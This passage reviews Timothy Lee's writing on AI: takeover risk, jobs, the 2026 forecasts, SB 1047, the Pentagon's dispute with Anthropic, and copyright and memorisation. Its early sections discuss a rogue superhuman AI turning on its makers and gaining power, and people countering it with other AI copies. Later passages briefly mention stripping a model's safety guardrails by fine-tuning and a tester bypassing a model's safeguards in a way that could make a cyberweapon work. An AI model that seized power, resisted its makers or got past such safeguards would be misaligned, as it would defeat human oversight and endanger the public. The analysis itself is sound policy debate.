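- Humans are on a path to building AI with superhuman intelligence.
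- Such systems will gain a great deal of power over the physical world.
- Nobody knows how to ensure that they use this power for good.

Lee accepts more of this than his title suggests. He thinks it is complacent to dismiss superhuman AI as too distant, because progress over the next decade could be fast. He also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that engineers grow AI systems through training, without understanding what develops inside them, and so cannot predictably design them to follow instructions or put human values first. He disagrees with them about power.

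Lee uses Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument about evolution to dispute their guess that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and begin designing new forms of life. To show that complex systems defy prediction, they write that if evolution ran again from a similar start, it would not produce the peacock's tail, and no amount of cleverness would tell anyone what it would produce. Lee replies that if living things are that unpredictable, a superintelligent AI would have to experiment on them, as people do, and experiments are slow and often fail. He thinks the same is true of wars and elections.

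A rogue AI would also start with few resources, because governments and large companies already control the money, factories and weapons. In chess, by contrast, a small difference in skill can decide the game because the players begin with equal pieces. In Lee's example from the Second World War, Enrico Fermi helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman held the power, because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages.

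This precedent is weaker than it looks, because Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win and were not trying to take over from their leaders. A rogue AI's lack of resources also matters less if people willingly supply them. A reader of the 2023 essay had already described a version of this, in which humans ask an AI for something powerful, such as a new virus or a publicity campaign, and cannot see that it will have terrible side effects. Lee's review is mostly about an AI that has to gain power from outside, against resistance.

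Lee's most original argument is that people could hold their own against a superhuman AI by taking advice from other AIs. A person playing against a chess program can get roughly even odds by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and rival companies to match it within a few months. The question is then whether the best AI can become much smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". If one copy of a model turned on its makers, they could prompt or retrain other copies to help them defend themselves.

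Lee agrees that training cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers want, yet he relies on training to supply loyal advisers, and he does not resolve this tension. An adviser doesn't need to be perfectly aligned to be useful, and people could check several against one another. But if the same training methods produced the same hidden faults in all of them, the second-best AI might be no safer than the best. Lee's argument also depends on a slow takeoff. He concedes that if an AI could master DNA in a week, it might be far enough ahead to outwit everyone.

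### Jobs

In April 2023, in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, Lee (2023) revisited a prediction by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2011 that software was "eating the world" and would transform industry after industry. Lee listed the successful internet start-ups founded since 2009. Many were social networks and messaging apps, which had mainly displaced other technology companies. Airbnb had only a modest share of the lodging business, and Uber was a slight improvement on taxis. People mostly went to the same schools and hospitals as before. American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, had grown more between 1962 and 1992 than in the next 30 years, when the internet spread.

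He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with large effects on people who work at computers and modest effects on everyone else. A robot plumber would need to climb ladders and handle small parts, and robots in 2023 were far from able to do either. Customers also pay for human company. In 2012 Starbucks told its baristas to stop making several drinks at once because customers complained that the work had become like an assembly line.

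Lee argued that when AI does take over part of a job, cheaper production can create more work. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of American tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010. Teller numbers fell after 2010 as customers moved to banking online and by phone, which makes the example less reassuring. Lee added that total employment depends mostly on spending across the economy, which Congress and the Federal Reserve can raise if AI pushes wages and prices down.

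More than three years later, the overall figures support Lee's view. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, but he has softened it. According to Newport, he now expects AI to replace large parts of existing jobs rather than the jobs themselves, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he is "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. In 2026 the economist Brad DeLong recommended Lee's 2023 article to readers as grounds for a "well-deserved victory lap".

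Falling employment among young workers is the main reason it is too early to say Lee was right about jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tracks payroll records covering about one in six American workers. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI shrank by just 0.2 per cent in the year to April 2026, according to another report in Fortune (2026). But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose about 10 per cent in the rest.

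AI may not explain the whole gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says only that AI may be part of the reason new graduates face a hard job market. The graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Lee did predict losses in some occupations. But he also bet that most companies would respond to more productive programmers by producing more software, and junior software developers are among the workers whose employment has fallen most noticeably.

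In July 2026 Lee defended his view on a podcast hosted by the writers Matt Yglesias and Jerusalem Demsas. Yglesias, who expects AI to wipe out much white-collar work, wrote in Slow Boring that economists rely too heavily on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, when workers always found something else to do. He also thinks Lee and Demsas are sentimental about the human touch. He argues that nobody would replace Lionel Messi with a robot, but that most people are not stars and half are below average.

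Lee and Demsas answered that a job is a bundle of tasks, so workers can spend more time on the tasks that AI doesn't take over. Yglesias and Demsas's outline in *Why AI might not replace us after all* also mentions the O-ring theory, the idea in economics that one bad step can ruin a whole product, which makes the remaining human steps more valuable as machines perfect the others. The outline summarises Lee's own answer as "it's all about timescales".

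Lee has conceded that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive work, so in the long run his case rests on physical skill and on customers who prefer humans. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, has studied that preference. He told Thompson (2026) that he had long been interested in what people want and how the economy adjusts to it, and in an interview with Patel he discussed why AI is unlikely to make demand collapse. The employment data so far cannot settle a question about the long run. The introduction to EconoFact's interview with the economist Jed Kolko, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), describes AI's effects as visible in share prices, investment and electricity use but hardly in the labour market, "at least not yet".

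### The forecasts for 2026

In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee, Williams and eight guests made forecasts with stated odds. They expected AI to keep improving quickly while its economic effects stayed modest.

| Forecast | Author | Confidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five big technology companies spend over $500 billion on capital projects | Lee | 75% | almost certainly right |
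| OpenAI earns $30 billion in the year and Anthropic $15 billion | Lee | 80% | very likely right for the two combined |
| AI completes 20-hour software tasks half the time | Williams | 55% | unsettled |
| US GDP in the third quarter is no more than 3.5% above a year earlier | Lee | 90% | probably right |

Lee was right about capital spending, and by a wide margin. In February, *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the same five companies' planned spending at $660 billion to $690 billion. Two months later, Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026) reported that four of them were spending more than $130 billion a quarter, which would exceed $500 billion in a year even without growth or any spending by Oracle, the fifth. By August, analysts expected the big American companies to spend about $800 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).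 But Lee had also expected spending to grow less than in 2025, when it rose from $241 billion to a little over $400 billion, and it was instead on course to grow about twice as much.

The revenue goals are for the calendar year, while AI companies usually announce annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a company that is growing fast, the annualized figure is much higher than what it collects in the year. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Even with no further growth, that would bring in:

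$100 billion × 6/12 = $50 billion from July to December

The two goals add up to $45 billion, which the companies should exceed in the second half of the year alone. Todd's combined figure doesn't show OpenAI's share. OpenAI expected to start the year at about $20 billion annualized and had to average 50% more than that to reach its goal.

Williams's forecast uses the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it about half the time. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it had over the longer run, or about 26 hours if it doubled every five months, as it had in 2025. Williams was therefore betting on the faster trend. In the Understanding AI comments, a reader noted that one prediction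 market gave a 36 per cent chance that METR would call the result ambiguous.

### Is a fast takeoff under way?

Lee chose GDP as a test because *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, has the economy "ballooning" by the end of 2027. He reasoned that if this were close to right, growth should already be unusual in late 2026. Axios reported annualised growth of 4.3 per cent for the third quarter, but that figure covers only one quarter. For GDP to be more than 3.5 per cent above its level a year earlier, annualised growth in the previous three quarters would have had to average more than about 3.2 per cent. Business investment, fuelled by the AI build-out, contributed to the strong quarter. So far this looks like a construction boom, though a takeoff could begin inside AI companies well before it showed up in GDP.

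Recent evidence on this point goes against Lee's view. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to believe AI research would be fully automated. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make research a quarter faster, because the slowest remaining steps limit overall progress.

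METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it concerns the models themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Using figures published by OpenAI, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from one company and measure how well models predict that company's own code, so they don't show that every ability is improving seven times faster.

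Google DeepMind reported the opposite experience in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code, but its progress had not sped up significantly and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The *AI 2027* forecasters had earlier found events running behind their scenario. One of them estimated in a comment on Second Thoughts, using an educated guess at how much AI was speeding up research, that progress in February 2026 was 17 per cent slower than predicted.

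Opinions have swung quickly in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how, within two months, Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to saying he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Lee's claim that a fast takeoff was not close was reasonable given the evidence in December 2025. A year later it is much harder to defend, although nobody has yet shown that AI can keep improving itself without people.

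Lee's expectation that rivals would stay close has held up better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities on 9 November 2026, and eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. People seeking advice from the second-best AI would therefore have had a system about as capable as the best. But that comparison covers only released models, and a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If AI improves itself at the speed Clark expects, the gap Lee considers safe could grow large enough to matter.

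## What has it said about AI regulation and copyright?

Lee's doubts about AI doom also make him skeptical of laws meant to prevent it. The most closely watched such proposal in the United States in 2024 was SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Lee spent a week talking to its supporters and critics. His main criticism was of its likely effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

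### SB 1047 and open-weight models

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Lee described its requirements in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published that July. The bill required developers to guard a model against unauthorised access during training and to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. They also had to write a safety policy that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, with fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training, plus punitive damages.

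Wiener softened the bill again in August. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than give an assurance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a nine-member board replaced a planned agency, and the attorney general had to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol.

Lee's example was Meta, which had just released Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open-weight model. Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 per cent of the threshold, so the next generation could easily have crossed it. The developer's duties also extended to modified versions of its model. Researchers had shown that a little extra training can remove a model's safety guardrails, and Meta cannot stop others from doing this to a model it has given away. Lee thought the only sure way for Meta to comply might be to stop releasing its largest models, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford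 to train their own.

Lee compared this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb. A future model might help someone carry out a $500 million cyberattack and still prevent far more damage by finding security holes. He was unsure whether a court would let Meta make that argument, and he expected cautious company lawyers to assume it would not. The bill's most important co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, believed that large models threatened human survival. Lee accepted that strict rules would make sense if that were true, but otherwise they looked like overkill to him.

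Supporters of the bill answered some of these objections. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, listed the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as supporters. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* argued that once Meta had tested a new model, outsiders could retrain it without testing it again, and that every big developer except Meta already ran similar tests. This addresses the fear that the bill would burden small developers directly, but not Lee's concern that Meta might be held responsible for what outsiders did and so would release nothing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of distorting several provisions, including the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered. Lee had also found that some critics were attacking text that Wiener had already removed.

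Lee also warned that increasingly capable models might escape the law, because regulators could not change the $100 million threshold and computing power gets cheaper every year. He thought people worried about dangerous AI should count that as a failure, since the danger comes from what a model can do, not what it cost. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

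A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but does not require them to vouch for how others use their models. Dean Ball, Lee's co-host on AI Summer at the time, supports it. In a February 2026 episode that Lee summarised on the podcast's page, Ball complained that nobody verifies whether companies keep their safety commitments. He called for something like financial auditing but opposed a federal licensing system.

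Ball and Lee disagree more about how much AI can already do. Ball thinks coding agents can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, if the user knows what to ask for. Lee answered that users still make important decisions about how to structure the software, and that the models struggle to plan over long periods. Because Ball rates AI's current abilities more highly, he treats automated AI research and catastrophic risk as urgent matters for governments, though he, like Lee, doubts that an "intelligence explosion" will follow.

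### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Lee's policy coverage shifted towards the government's power over AI companies. In late February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The same day, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. A few hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which Sam Altman said contained the same two restrictions.

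Lee examined the contract language OpenAI released and did not believe this. In *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, he noted that the surveillance clause relied on laws that were in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The weapons clause required human control only where law or Pentagon policy already did. Lee considered the weapons issue less pressing because the most capable models need too much computing power to run inside a drone.

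Lee admired Anthropic's stand but doubted that any contract would have made much difference, since the Pentagon could turn to Elon Musk's xAI or to open-weight models. He wanted Congress to set rules for all government use of AI. Ball was more concerned with what the government had done to Anthropic. In a joint episode with the podcast Scaling Laws, recorded on 4 March, he described the designation as an assault on private property with no clear limit. The two positions are compatible but lead to different remedies, because a court could restore Anthropic's business while leaving the surveillance that worries Lee legal.

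Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March rested on Section 3252, a 2011 statute that lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had told Lee that the government would struggle to defend using Section 3252 against an American company. He could find no case of its use, and thought Hegseth's threats during the negotiations would make the security rationale look like a pretext. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, another guest on the joint episode, thought the 2018 act was also a weak basis for acting against a domestic company.

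Anthropic had to challenge the two statutes in different courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin heard the Section 3252 case in California. Parloff (2026) reported in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the government's lawyer said AI models are opaque in a way that a rifle is not. He argued that the Pentagon could not inspect each update for hidden guardrails, so it had to be able to trust the supplier. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the same was true of every leading AI company, and that a saboteur would have promised anything rather than argue publicly about restrictions. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business with Anthropic, as Rozenshtein had told Lee in February.

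On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security". A month later a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, explains that the act defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "manipulate" a system. The majority read that word to mean control, even without bad intent, so a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms can qualify. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act at deceptive sabotage. Rozenshtein's doubts about the statute he had expected the Pentagon to use therefore proved right, but the appeals court rejected Frazier's doubts about the 2018 act.

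### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The second, shorter dispute began on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Lee called Rozenshtein and released their conversation the following Monday.

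Rozenshtein regarded this order as legally stronger than the Pentagon's designation. The department did not publish its reasoning, but in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought it had probably used the export-control regulations. These treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and let officials impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to restrict access to an AI model.

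The ban on ordinary use was the weakest part. A model's weights clearly count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad types a question. Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of American software, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such use.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed this, saying the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Lee's summary of the podcast, Rozenshtein said Trump's officials had scrapped the Biden administration's detailed rule on exporting AI models as bad for business, then improvised a more disruptive order.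 He also feared that unpredictable controls would drive away the foreign-born researchers American AI companies depend on.

The government let selected agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Rozenshtein argued more broadly that if officials are going to switch off AI models, Congress should first set standards and a procedure. In March, Lee had reached much the same conclusion about military contracts.

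### Why *The New York Times* might win

Lee has written about copyright for about two decades, and in Understanding AI he has warned AI companies more often than he has reassured them. Two months after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, he and the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann published *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, disagreeing with a widely shared post that had given the newspaper a "near zero probability of winning".

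AI companies rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Lee and Grimmelmann concentrate on purpose and market effect, which tend to decide cases. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a very different purpose from the original, and if it does not replace sales of the original.

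The AI industry's best precedent is Google Books. Google scanned millions of books without permission to build a search engine, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that this was fair use. The search engine helped people find books, which is a different purpose from reading them for enjoyment or learning. Google also showed only short snippets and prevented anyone from piecing together a whole book from them.

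Lee and Grimmelmann thought OpenAI was in a weaker position than Google had been, because its models sometimes reproduce what they have copied. The *Times* had submitted 100 examples of GPT-4 producing long, nearly verbatim passages from its articles. When Lee and Grimmelmann asked GPT-4 to draw an Italian plumber from a video game, it drew Nintendo's Mario, including the white gloves and the M on his hat. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug, whereas Google had been able to tell the court that its system could not do it at all.

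Two older cases supported the warning. In 2000 MP3.com bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them to its servers, so that customers who could prove they owned a CD could stream it. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their own research. Both companies lost, although an individual could probably have done the same legally. The copyright owners in both cases already sold licences for similar uses, so the judges could see a market that the copying harmed. Nobody was selling licences for book search when Google won. AI training fell somewhere between these cases and Google's, and every licensing deal that AI companies signed would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

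The judge in the MP3.com case set damages at $25,000 per CD. At that rate, OpenAI would owe $25 billion for every million *Times* articles. Lee and Grimmelmann did not expect such an award, since judges would hesitate to shut down a service with tens of millions of users and could award less or push for a settlement. In *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag agreed that the suit was serious but said copyright had posed the same challenge to earlier technologies that depend on copying, such as search engines and plagiarism detectors.

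### How much of Harry Potter a model remembers

Researchers can measure how rare copying by language models is. In June 2025, Lee's Understanding AI article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* described a study by researchers at Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University. The researchers tested five open-weight models on 36 books, which they split into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

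They did not have to generate any text to do this. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers could look up the probability of each correct token and multiply them together. They counted a passage as memorised if the result was above 50 per cent. This is a strict test, as the average probability needed for each token shows:

p⁵⁰ > 0.5, so p > 0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986

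A passage counts as memorised only if the model assigns a probability near 100 per cent to every correct token. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 per cent for a Meta model of similar size from 2023. Llama 3.1 had also memorised much of *The Hobbit* and *1984*, but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

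Lee did not know why the newer model remembered so much more. Meta had trained it on more than ten times as much text, perhaps going through the same books repeatedly or picking up quotations from fan sites. Mark Lemley, one of the study's authors, doubted that quotations could explain it, since fans tend to quote the same few passages. (Lemley had been one of Meta's lawyers until that January.)

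Memorisation matters in court because it supports more than one theory of infringement. The plaintiffs can argue that training is illegal because it involves copying books, that the finished model contains a copy, or that the model infringes when it reproduces a passage for a user. The Google Books ruling helps the companies most against the argument about training. It helps Meta much less if Llama itself contains a copy of Harry Potter, because Google never let anyone download its database of books. Lee noted that copyright law, like SB 1047, might discourage companies from releasing open models. The researchers could run the test only because Meta publishes its weights, while a company that keeps its model private can filter the output and hide the evidence.

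A reader objected that continuing a passage is not the same as producing the book, and that nobody without a copy of the book could get more than a page or two out of Llama. The researchers later answered that objection by getting Llama 3.1 to generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening prompt. They also found that most models do not memorise most books. This helps the companies, because a court may not let thousands of authors sue together if their situations differ so much.

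### What the courts have done

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025, and both called it transformative. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about half a million books, or roughly $3,000 each. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal.

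Lee and Grimmelmann were right that copyright could cost an AI company a lot of money, but wrong about the reason. Their article concerned copied output and lost licence fees, while Anthropic paid because of where it got its books. Neither ruling properly tested their argument about output. The writers suing Anthropic did not claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users, and those suing Meta could get Llama to reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of their books. Grimmelmann told Lee in June 2026 that courts seemed to accept training itself as fair use, but that the new evidence of memorisation was complicating the companies' defence.

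The *Times* case will test that argument. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in early September 2026 to rule without a trial. (Axios has a licensing deal with OpenAI.) OpenAI cited the two California rulings and studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper. The *Times* replied that the California plaintiffs had not shown that AI output competed with their books, and that a New York court must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit decided both Google Books and Texaco, so each side has a binding precedent to cite. The Justice Department backed OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any harm to publishers. Stein's decision was still some months away, and a trial was possible in 2027.

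Grimmelmann and Lee also discussed a newer problem. A programmer had used an AI agent to rewrite an open-source library from scratch so that he could release it without the original licence's conditions. Software companies have long done something similar with two teams, one that describes what a program does and another that writes a new version without ever seeing the original code. Grimmelmann thought the AI rewrite was legally shaky because the model had probably seen the original code in training. If courts allow it, any company could strip open-source software of the conditions that keep it free.
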